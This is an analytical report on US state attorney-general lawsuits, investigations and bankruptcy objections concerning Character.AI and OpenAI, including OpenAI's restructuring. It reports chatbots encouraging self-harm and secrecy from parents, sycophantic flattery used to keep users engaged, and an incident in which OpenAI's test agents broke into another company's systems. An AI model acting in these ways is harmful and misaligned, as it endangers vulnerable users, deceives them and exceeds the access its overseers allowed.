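On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that by late November it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It also promised interim restrictions and a separate version of the service for minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing over chatbots, said he had not seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation. The company called the steps "extraordinary" and in many respects more conservative than its peers', according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

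According to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), minors could still use a feature called Stories despite the ban, setting up scenarios between AI characters. The *Complaint* alleged that these scenarios included explicit relationships and violence. It also alleged that children could get back into open-ended chats by entering a false birthdate, although the company claimed to have introduced age checks.

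*Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) links the ban to both litigation and regulatory pressure. The private suits probably mattered most, because they came first and led to the state investigations. The company was also short of money, and a few large verdicts could have put it out of business. According to court documents cited by PPC Land, Character.AI's operating costs were about $30 million a month, and it had only about 139,000 paying subscribers in December 2024. At $10 a month each, those subscribers would have brought in about $1.4 million a month.

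State pressure is a weaker explanation for the choice Character.AI made. The August letter listed no safeguards and went to a dozen other recipients, so it can't explain why Character.AI went further than its peers. But Texas was investigating the company directly, and its second investigation had begun ten weeks before the announcement. Settling with a family would not have ended either investigation. A state can also seek an order covering every child in its territory, which makes removing a dangerous feature more attractive than paying one plaintiff at a time.

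Publicity also hurt Character.AI commercially. In the fall of 2025 Disney demanded that the company remove chatbots based on Disney characters, complaining that some were sexually exploitive and that they damaged its reputation. Character.AI said it had removed them. Publicity also added to the other two pressures, since news coverage of one family's case could bring in new plaintiffs and investigators. The ban is therefore reasonable evidence that combined pressure can change a product, but we can't infer much from it about what the attorneys general could have achieved alone.

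### State lawsuits in 2026

Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, settled with Garcia and other families in January 2026 on confidential terms. OpenClassActions says the court dismissed Garcia's case that month and gave the parties time to complete the deal, while Jones dates the dismissal to October. The case ended without a verdict on what had caused her son's death.

Kentucky sued Character.AI on January 8, 2026, becoming the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Russell Coleman, the state's Republican attorney general, also named Shazeer and De Freitas as defendants. He accused them and the company of unfair and deceptive practices and alleged that the product encouraged suicide, self-injury and isolation and exposed minors to sexual content. The complaint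 mentions chatbots based on characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, which appeal to children far too young to use the service.

Coleman also brought claims under Kentucky's data protection law. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*, he alleged that the company had failed to install age gates, verify identities or obtain parents' consent, and he sought damages and an order changing its practices. The state also alleged that the company used children's personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this.

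The complaint's allegations about the decision to launch Character.AI are the ones closest to the wider debate over AI safety. Shazeer and De Freitas had been principal engineers on LaMDA, a Google language model built for open-ended conversation. Google executives did not release it to the public, citing unresolved safety and ethical concerns. Kentucky alleges that the two founders knew of those concerns, left to sell similar technology, and released Character.AI in September 2022 without finishing safety work they had endorsed that February. The complaint quotes Shazeer saying in 2023 that the plan was to "launch as fast as we can".

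Kentucky is in effect asking a court to treat a premature release as evidence of unlawful conduct. The same reasoning could apply to a company that released a more capable model before finishing its own safety tests. A state making that argument would still need to tie it to a consumer protection violation, and Kentucky has the advantage that children already use the product.

Pennsylvania sued Character.AI on May 1, 2026, accusing it of practicing medicine unlawfully. Lawyers for the state's State Department, not the attorney general, brought the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*. The suit applies licensing law to the concern behind the Texas investigation. Character.AI declined to discuss the case but said its characters were fictional and every chat carried prominent disclaimers warning users not to rely on the characters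 for professional advice.

Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) described a shift from inquiries to enforcement and reported that some companies were already changing their policies to prepare for investigations. By November, Character.AI was bankrupt and Kentucky's claims were still unproven. Bankruptcy normally halts private suits against a company. A state can usually continue a case to enforce its consumer protection law, but it cannot simply collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy. Kentucky also sued the founders, who are not bankrupt.

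### The bankruptcy sale

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* also listed its legal troubles as a cause. State enforcement may have contributed, but the company had been spending far more than it earned from subscribers long before any state sued it.

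Disney, which had objected to the chatbots a year earlier, opened the bidding with $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and certain legal claims. The chatbot service and its users' conversations were also for sale.

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general filed a notice with the court. They warned that Character.AI's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General. Their investigation had identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The allegations included that chatbots encouraged children to use illegal drugs, commit crimes and hide content from their parents (Minnesota Attorney General, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026).

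The attorneys general had asked Character.AI to meet nine conditions for protecting users' data, but the company's 48-page draft sale contract included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). On November 14, the company chose an opening bidder for the chatbot service, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

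The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, of which over 2.1 million belonged to registered minors. It included conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, each linked to a user's profile and IP address. Some accounts came with risk scores Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged. The company still held earlier conversations a year after the 2025 ban restricted new ones.

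The company's privacy policy had stated, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration," as Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have had to follow that policy or honor requests to delete data, and could have resold the conversations.

This time 42 attorneys general objected. Florida, Maryland and Missouri joined the group and Massachusetts left it. Texas, which had investigated the company twice, took part in neither filing. The coalition asked the court to reject the terms and exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale. It also complained that Character.AI had given bidders information about its safety failures but had not given that information to the court, the states or users, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General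 Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The states objected separately to Disney's license, according to Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (2026).

The attorneys general also wanted the court to exclude AI models trained on the sensitive data. Deleting a conversation does not remove what a model has learned from it, and people can sometimes extract personal information from a trained model. The coalition cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, had required companies to destroy models. In 2022 the commission required WW International, which owned a children's weight-loss app called Kurbo, to destroy any models built with data the app had collected from children under 13. Destroying a model is a far harsher remedy for an AI company than deleting records,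 because the model may be its most valuable asset.

The states made some progress in late November, when Judge Brendan Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder only on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it. That was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). Smirks and Pangs then won the auction, raising its cash offer to $24.7 million, according to *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026).

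The final terms exclude the accounts of users under 18 and the associated data, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The company did not credit the attorneys general, and an independent privacy ombudsman had also joined the case. Still, the exclusion matches one of the coalition's specific demands and came within two weeks of its objection, which is stronger evidence of state influence than anything that followed the 2025 letters. The company needed a judge's approval to complete the sale, so it had a reason to address objections it might otherwise have ignored.

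### Safeguards without a court order

If Character.AI identifies minors by the ages they gave, the exclusion won't cover children who entered false birthdates, and their conversations will go to the buyer. The sale also includes adults' conversations and the AI models, regardless of what data the company trained them on.

The exclusion is still firmer than the 2025 ban on open-ended chats, because it is a term of a contract that needs court approval, while the ban began as a company announcement. The company has assured users that Smirks and Pangs is committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards, but the new owner could later decide that teenage users are worth the legal risk. A state would then have to start a new case, or rely on an existing one such as Kentucky's, and prove that the change broke the law. If a consent decree bound the new owner, the state could instead ask the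 judge to hold it in contempt.

An earlier order would have given the states an enforceable right in bankruptcy court, although the parties might still have disputed whether it bound the buyer, because Character.AI asked to sell its assets free of claims to the fullest extent the law allows. Instead, about two years after the first investigations began, the states were asking for protections that the company had never been legally required to provide.

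Voluntary action had the advantage of speed. Character.AI restricted minors' chats within a month of announcing the change, before any state had sued it. But when a statute already requires a safeguard, keeping it depends less on the company's goodwill. The attorneys general relied on such requirements in their November objection, Hong reported, arguing that the platform could not be sold without the protections required by state consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws. Shannon is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8, and could make such protections a condition of approving it.

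## State lawsuits against OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users

OpenAI is a much bigger defendant than Character.AI. Florida values it at more than $850 billion. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, a coalition of states demanded OpenAI's records less than two weeks later, and eight more states sued on October 14. If any of the nine suits succeeds, a court could order a leading AI developer to make changes that attorneys general could only request in 2025.

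### Florida's suit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced the case in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The case grew out of an April criminal investigation tied to a shooting at Florida State University, according to Harvey. Uthmeier sued five OpenAI entities, including the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. He also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whom he wants to hold personally liable. He alleges that Altman chose which ChatGPT features went into production and pushed out the GPT-4o model without a sufficient safety review.

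In its complaint, Florida contrasts OpenAI's marketing with ChatGPT's record. The company told parents on LinkedIn that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". It advertised the chatbot as able to help run a 2,000-acre farm, and Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Against these claims, Florida cites an international study that found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events, and OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had drifted toward "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies. The study is weak evidence about ChatGPT in particular because it covered several chatbots, but the admission is stronger, since it came from the defendant.

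Florida also has to show harm to Floridians. It alleges that several people in the state died after ChatGPT gave advice about self-harm or violence. But some of its best-known examples involve people from elsewhere, including Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, and Allan Brooks, a Canadian.

The complaint has ten counts. The first four fall under Florida's consumer protection law, and most of the others come from common law, which judges have developed case by case.

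| Count | What Florida has to prove |
|---|---|
| 1. Unfair practices | The conduct offends public policy and is unethical or substantially injurious. Florida also argues that users could not reasonably avoid the injury and that no benefit outweighs it. |
| 2. Unconscionable practices | Users had no meaningful choice, and the terms unreasonably favored OpenAI. |
| 3. Deceptive practices | A statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to that person's detriment. |
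| 4. Unfair use of children's data | OpenAI broke federal rules on data from children under 13. |
| 5. Negligence | OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and this caused foreseeable harm. |
| 6. Gross negligence | OpenAI consciously disregarded an exceptional danger. |
| 7. Design defect | ChatGPT is a product with an unreasonably dangerous design, and the design caused harm. |
| 8. Failure to warn | OpenAI gave inadequate warnings of dangers it knew or should have known about, and this caused harm. |
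| 9. Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI made a false statement about teenagers' safety, and consumers relied on it and suffered for it. |
| 10. Public nuisance | OpenAI's conduct harmed public health or another right that the public shares. |

As in the Texas investigation of therapist chatbots, deception is probably the easiest claim to prove. Fraud is harder because it ordinarily requires proof that a company knew its statement was false, and Florida alleges only that OpenAI knew "or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. The unconscionability count also looks weak because the Florida test depends partly on unfair contract terms, while the state's main complaints are about misleading safety claims and missing safeguards.

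To prove a design defect, Florida argues that OpenAI could have offered a chatbot without the harmful features, run the safety tests its own scientists recommended, and kept its safety research teams instead of dissolving them. A judge may doubt that the last two alternatives count as product designs, because they are ways of running an AI laboratory. They also bring the case closer to the wider debate over AI safety than most of its allegations do. The state's lawyers also cite OpenAI's and Altman's warnings about human extinction as evidence that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits. That argument is weak, because such warnings mostly concern future systems far more powerful than ChatGPT.

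Florida wants damages, restitution, a permanent injunction and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. It alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. If a court counted one such violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

The injunction Florida seeks could matter more for safety. The state alleges that OpenAI unfairly designed and offered ChatGPT "without adequate safety testing," among other things, and asks the court to ban any practices that broke the law. Such an order would cover OpenAI's testing, but the judge would first have to decide what "adequate" means.

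### The multistate subpoena

On June 12, OpenAI confirmed that it was cooperating with an investigation by a coalition of attorneys general, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). New York and California lead the investigation, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. New York's subpoena covers how OpenAI keeps users engaged, how ChatGPT treats minors and older people, and the company's internal policies for its models.

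The size of the coalition is less certain than in the headlines. Harvey describes it as the same 42 states that sent the December 2025 letter, but California did not sign that letter, and some signers represented territories. OpenAI declined to identify the states, according to The Next Web (2026).

The subpoena came about a week after OpenAI confidentially filed to go public in a listing that could value it at nearly $1 trillion. Public companies must disclose major legal risks to investors, so OpenAI had added reason to want the investigation resolved.

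Internal records would help the states where their public evidence is weakest. Florida can use published statements to show what OpenAI promised, but it needs emails, test results and usage data to show what staff knew and why they chose particular features.

### Eight suits on one day

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, each in its own courts. The attorneys general coordinated the suits and shared outside lawyers, and large passages of the complaints are identical, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, had also joined the December 2025 letter.

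Bird said that filing separately let each attorney general use that state's own consumer law (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, wanted a jury of Nebraskans to judge the harm to Nebraska. Separate suits also spread the states' risk, since a loss in Idaho would not bind a court in Kansas. OpenAI must defend similar claims in nine state courts, counting Florida's, and could face conflicting orders. Many of the private suits against the company, by contrast, are now coordinated in a single California proceeding.

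The states rely mainly on existing laws. Iowa, Kansas and West Virginia invoked their consumer protection laws, according to *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026). Nebraska added its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, and Montana brought a claim under state privacy law. After Kentucky sued Character.AI, Bloomberg Government had predicted that other states would adapt Kentucky's legal theories to their own laws.

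The eight states seek financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Kris Kobach, the Republican attorney general of Kansas, said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where members had introduced more than 150 AI bills, most of which had not received even a committee vote.

### Safety claims

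The main theory in all eight suits is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT assisted with violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also dispute OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable", citing bad tax advice among other examples.

Bernard and Hendrix report that the states accuse OpenAI of creating a false appearance of safety, including by giving its app an age rating of 12+ or 13+ and by pledging to put a larger share of its computing power into safety research. The states say OpenAI did not keep that pledge. The states also cite whistleblowers as evidence that the company knew of the dangers and still released one model after another without enough testing.

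Some of these claims are much easier to use in court than others. Judges often dismiss vague praise as "puffery" that no reasonable buyer would rely on, and OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" may fall into that category. "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is more specific, and a state could test it by checking how ChatGPT responded on teenagers' accounts. The computing pledge is even easier to check against company records. But a state would have trouble showing that the pledge misled consumers to their detriment, because few parents are likely to have chosen ChatGPT because of how OpenAI divides its computing power.

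OpenAI can also comply with deception law either by making ChatGPT safer or by promising less. A developer that had never pledged computing power to safety research could not face a claim for breaking such a pledge, so a state victory on this point might discourage other companies from making public commitments. Florida's unfairness claim about inadequate testing doesn't have this drawback, because it does not depend on what OpenAI promised.

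That claim would also challenge Altman's account of how the company learns to make its products safe. In a 2025 talk that Florida's lawyers quote, he described an iterative process of releasing systems "while the stakes are relatively low". Florida argues that the stakes were already high for vulnerable users. The dispute is partly about who should bear the risk of finding a model's flaws, since releasing a product to learn about its dangers exposes the public to them first.

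### Children's data and dependence

The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting and using children's data without getting proper consent or taking adequate steps to find out which users are children. Florida alleges that ChatGPT collects data as soon as someone starts typing, even without an account, and that a child can open an account with a false birthdate. Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 unless the company notifies parents and obtains verifiable consent.

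Florida's lawyers judge OpenAI's conduct by the standards of the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, but they expressly do not sue under it. This probably helps keep the case in state court, because attorneys general have to enforce the act in federal court. The federal standard is still a difficulty for Florida, because a service that is not directed to children breaks the act only if the operator has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's data. OpenAI could argue that knowing some children lie about their age is different from knowing that a particular user is a child.

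The claims about dependence concern ChatGPT's design. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. Florida also cites the memory feature, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and switched on by default. The feature carries personal details from one conversation into later ones, and Florida alleges that this lets ChatGPT simulate a real relationship. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

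To win an unfairness claim like Florida's, a state must prove substantial injury, and heavy use alone may not be enough. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI set out to make users dependent, though proof of that purpose would strengthen the claim and support higher penalties. OpenAI's public account of GPT-4o's sycophancy helps both sides. The company chose to reward answers that users liked, which supports the states, but it described the resulting flattery as a mistake and withdrew the update that caused it. Records of how staff weighed user retention against safety would be better evidence than either side's account.

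### Iowa's count on testing agents

All eight suits raise concerns about AI agents that act deceptively or commit computer crimes. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Only Iowa is reported to have brought a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird had already led 15 states in demanding answers about the break-in, according to her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

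Iowa's count is the most direct attempt in these cases to apply consumer protection law to a loss of control over an AI system, but the law is an awkward fit. Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act, which Carolino lists for the state's suit, covers unfair or deceptive conduct connected with selling or advertising goods and services. The model that attacked Hugging Face was experimental, and the best-known victim was a company, not an Iowa family using ChatGPT.

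Iowa therefore has to connect the tests to consumers. It could argue that OpenAI misled customers about how carefully it tests its models, or that dangerous testing exposes people to a risk they cannot avoid. The first argument is more conventional, and under it OpenAI could keep testing the same way if it described the practice honestly. The second would give states much more power over AI development, but a judge would have to accept that people who never bought or used the experimental model can count as injured consumers.

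### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says it has already built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company wanted to work with states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". The states could respond that, by their own count, ChatGPT has nearly half of the US chatbot market.

According to OpenAI's account in Levy's report, ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and older, and users under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian. The company designed the version for teenagers to limit graphic or sexually explicit material and content about violence, eating disorders and self-harm. ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions, and outside experts review the company's policies and the model's behavior.

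These protections make the broadest accusations hard to support. JB McCuskey, West Virginia's attorney general, said that ChatGPT had "no guardrails" for conversations about suicide or school shootings. The complaints make the more defensible claim that some guardrails are easy to get around. Requiring parental permission protects few children if OpenAI does not check that a parent gave it. Protections introduced in 2026 do not address claims about earlier harm, though a judge may decide that they make a broad injunction unnecessary.

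OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. The figures suggest that dependence is not typical, but a small group of teenagers could still be talking to the chatbot for hours, and the states are most worried about those users.

At the October press conference, Bird quoted Altman as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. The remark sounded callous next to accounts of teenagers' deaths, but the unfairness test Florida relies on does weigh benefits against injuries. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT helps far more people than it harms. The states can reply that the relevant comparison is with a safer version, which would keep most of those benefits.

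All nine cases are at an early stage. Florida's has moved furthest. On September 28, the state asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI and Altman, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026). Such an order would bind them before a trial. Judges normally consider whether the side requesting one is likely to win, so a ruling could indicate early how strong the states' claims are.

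### The Meta settlement as a model

The states could follow their recent success against Meta. In August 2026, the company agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, Levy reports. The deal ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. Bernard and Hendrix see many of the same claims in the October suits, including allegations of false assurances to parents, designs that encourage compulsive use and the collection of children's data without consent.

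Some reports give much smaller figures for what states won from Meta, but those figures come from different cases. Newsroom America, summarizing an article from the newsletter Platformer, gives $942 million, which equals the sum of New Mexico's $375 million jury verdict and the $567 million that a judge ordered Meta to pay in August. The Next Web gives $381 million for jury verdicts in March against Meta and Google in New Mexico and California. That total appears to include the same $375 million, which would leave about $6 million for the California case.

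All three figures come from litigation over social media. The safety measures in Levy's account of the $18 billion settlement apply to Facebook and Instagram, and he mentions none for Meta's chatbots. The settlement is therefore useful for understanding the states' legal strategy, but a poor basis for estimating what a chatbot case is worth. Nearly every state had claims against Meta, which settled after a trial had begun. Nine states have sued OpenAI over harm to users, and none has yet tested its evidence at trial.

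OpenAI may be easier to sue in one respect than social media companies, which have long relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot company has a weaker claim to that protection because its own system writes the replies, and The Next Web reports that courts have rejected the defense for chatbots. The states still have to prove that those replies, or the way OpenAI designed and sold the product, broke the law.

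A settlement with one company might also affect others. The safety measures in Meta's settlement bound only Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI is already asking for industry-wide rules, and if it accepted costly safeguards in a settlement, it would have a stronger commercial reason to want its rivals to do the same.

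## How California and Delaware gained a say in OpenAI's restructuring

In 2025, Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware won promises from OpenAI without suing. The company wanted to restructure and needed them not to fight its plan in court. Their leverage came from charity law, which applied because OpenAI had started out as a charity.

### OpenAI's charitable assets

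OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The founders expected donations to pay for the research, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from the company's lawyers to Bonta. But the cost of computing power soon exceeded what donors might give. GPT-3, which came out in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

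In 2019 the nonprofit therefore created a for-profit company that it controlled. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The company warned investors that its duty to the mission came before profit.

A charity's assets must serve its stated purpose, and an attorney general can go to court if the directors divert them. Jennings had authority because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, which made her the representative of its beneficiaries, all of humanity. Bonta had authority because OpenAI is headquartered and operates in San Francisco. OpenAI's lawyers mentioned disagreements over the scope of his office's powers and over which state's law applied, but declined to argue them while the company was cooperating with both offices.

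The two sides also disagreed about what the charity owned. Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group, told Bonta that if OpenAI became a for-profit business, the assets of the whole charitable enterprise would have to go to charitable purposes, citing the conversion of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer. Replying to a similar argument in 2025, OpenAI's lawyers said that the health care cases relied on a statute about health facilities. They said OpenAI's charitable assets were mainly the nonprofit's financial stakes in the for-profit company. The nonprofit had received those stakes in 2019 in exchange for other assets, at a price based on an independent valuation.

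The nonprofit's control of OpenAI was valuable in addition to its old stakes in the company, though OpenAI's view was that the nonprofit could exchange those stakes for shares of equal value without losing anything. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, a critical account of the restructuring, reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz valued control alone at 20 to 40 percent of the new company.

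Private opponents had a much harder time getting into court than the attorneys general, who did not need to show standing, the legal right to bring a case. Elon Musk, an early donor who now runs a competing AI company, sued to stop the restructuring but first had to show that he had standing. Obsolete reports that the judge made clear she could block the restructuring if he had it. Musk also asked Bonta for relator status, which lets a private person sue in the state's name, but Bonta's office refused in April 2025.

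### Why OpenAI could not afford an objection

OpenAI had promised investors that it would convert to a for-profit structure within two years or let them withdraw their money, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). Obsolete puts the sum at risk at $26.6 billion. A lawsuit by an attorney general could have put that money at risk by lasting past the deadline, even if it ultimately failed.

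The company's lawyers told Bonta much the same thing in May 2025, while urging him to let the plan go ahead. They wrote that many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because its structure did not offer ordinary shares, and that the investments it did secure depended on "near-term structure changes". Meanwhile, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year, and Google had committed $75 billion.

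Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, doubted that OpenAI needed the change. He argued that a cap of 100 times the capital invested did not really limit OpenAI's ability to raise money. He may be right about the cap, but OpenAI still faced a deadline under its investors' conditions.

OpenAI also had some leverage. Its executives privately told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company might leave California if it did not get its way. California would then have lost one of its most valuable companies, but the move would not have affected Delaware's authority over the nonprofit.

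### Delaware's review and the campaigns

Jennings began her review on October 9, 2024, after news reports that OpenAI planned to convert. She wrote to the company's lawyers asking to see the terms before any deal closed, so that "charitable assets are not transferred to private interests without due consideration". Bret Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, responded that the nonprofit would continue to exist and receive full value for its stake, but he did not say that it would stay in control.

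According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI in Regulator Talks to Become For-Profit Company* (2024), Bonta's office was also in early talks with the company by November, and regulators were expected to examine how OpenAI valued its intellectual property, including ChatGPT. In December OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a business with a stated public mission besides profit. The nonprofit would no longer control the company.

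Jennings disclosed her investigation in an amicus brief (a filing by a non-party) in Musk's lawsuit (Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025)). The brief showed the court and OpenAI's investors that Delaware, which had the power to challenge the deal, had not yet decided its position. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the attorneys general were trying to protect the public interest in the new structure, whereas Musk wanted to stop the restructuring.

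Jennings hired independent counsel and the investment bank Moelis & Company, as financial adviser, to analyze the transaction. One of her stated aims was fair treatment for the nonprofit, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. Her office therefore needed an estimate of what the nonprofit's stake was worth that did not come from OpenAI. The available figures differed widely and came from interested parties. Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit in February 2025, which OpenAI called a sham. The nonprofit eventually received 26 percent of the new company, worth about $130 billion. That implies a value of $500 billion for the whole business, and few state charity regulators ever review a transaction of that size.

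Opponents of the restructuring pressured both offices. Public Citizen had been asking them to investigate OpenAI since the nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023 and then took him back, according to The Markup (2025). Meta wrote to Bonta on December 12, 2024, urging him to stop the conversion and warning of "seismic implications for Silicon Valley" if startups could have nonprofit tax status until they began to make money.

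Two larger campaigns followed in April 2025. On April 9, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to block the restructuring, have the charity's assets properly valued and transfer them to charities independent of OpenAI. Later that month, ten former OpenAI employees, backed by three Nobel Prize winners, asked both attorneys general to block the plan. Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at the company, said he was worried about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created" (Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*).

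The former employees' concern was much closer to catastrophic risk than anything in the consumer cases. They feared that OpenAI would build AI that outperforms humans and by then would no longer be bound by a mission to prevent grievous harm. Consumer protection law barely addresses who should control such a system, but charity law let the former employees raise the question with officials who had the power to act on it.

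OpenAI's lawyers tried to discredit the petition by pointing out that its arguments echoed those of competitors who would profit from OpenAI's downfall. That criticism was fair of Musk and Meta, but it was a weak answer to the petitioners, who wanted the money to go to independent charities.

### The change of plan in May 2025

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The revised plan kept all the other steps of the original, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The table compares the two plans with the structure they were meant to replace.

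| | Structure from 2019 | Original plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the business | Capped-profit company | PBC | PBC |
| Who controls it | The nonprofit | The PBC's own board, independent of the nonprofit | The nonprofit, which appoints and can remove the PBC's directors |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped, according to reports | Uncapped |
| The nonprofit's financial interest | A capped stake and all profit beyond the caps | Payment for its old stake | Shares in the PBC |

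OpenAI's lawyers defended the revised plan in their letter to Bonta ten days later. They said it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control, and treated the April petition as a misunderstanding. But the petitioners had been describing the original plan, which OpenAI had since changed and which, by Jennings's account, would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the business.

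The lawyers quoted a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit in which former employees called the 2019 structure a "fundamental safeguard" for the mission. Five months earlier, OpenAI had announced a plan to abandon that structure.

### The letter of September 5, 2025

Bonta and Jennings spent the following months reviewing the revised plan. During that time, they also became concerned by reports of deaths linked to ChatGPT. They met OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington, Delaware, in the first week of September and wrote to the company's board that Friday.

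The letter cited two cases, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. The first was the suicide of "one young Californian" after long exchanges with an OpenAI chatbot. The Californian was Adam Raine, 16, whose death Florida would later cite. His parents had sued OpenAI and Altman in August, alleging that ChatGPT coached him on methods of self-harm and urged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family. The second was the Connecticut murder-suicide that the December letter would also cite. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that ChatGPT fueled the man's paranoia.

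The attorneys general wrote, "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work." They called the deaths "unacceptable" and said they had told OpenAI's lawyers that safety was a "non-negotiable priority", especially for children (Awesome Capital's *States warn OpenAI of ‘serious concerns’ with chatbot* (2025)). They also requested information about the company's current safety precautions, according to Cryptopolitan's *State AGs warn OpenAI over child safety concerns with ChatGPT* (2025).

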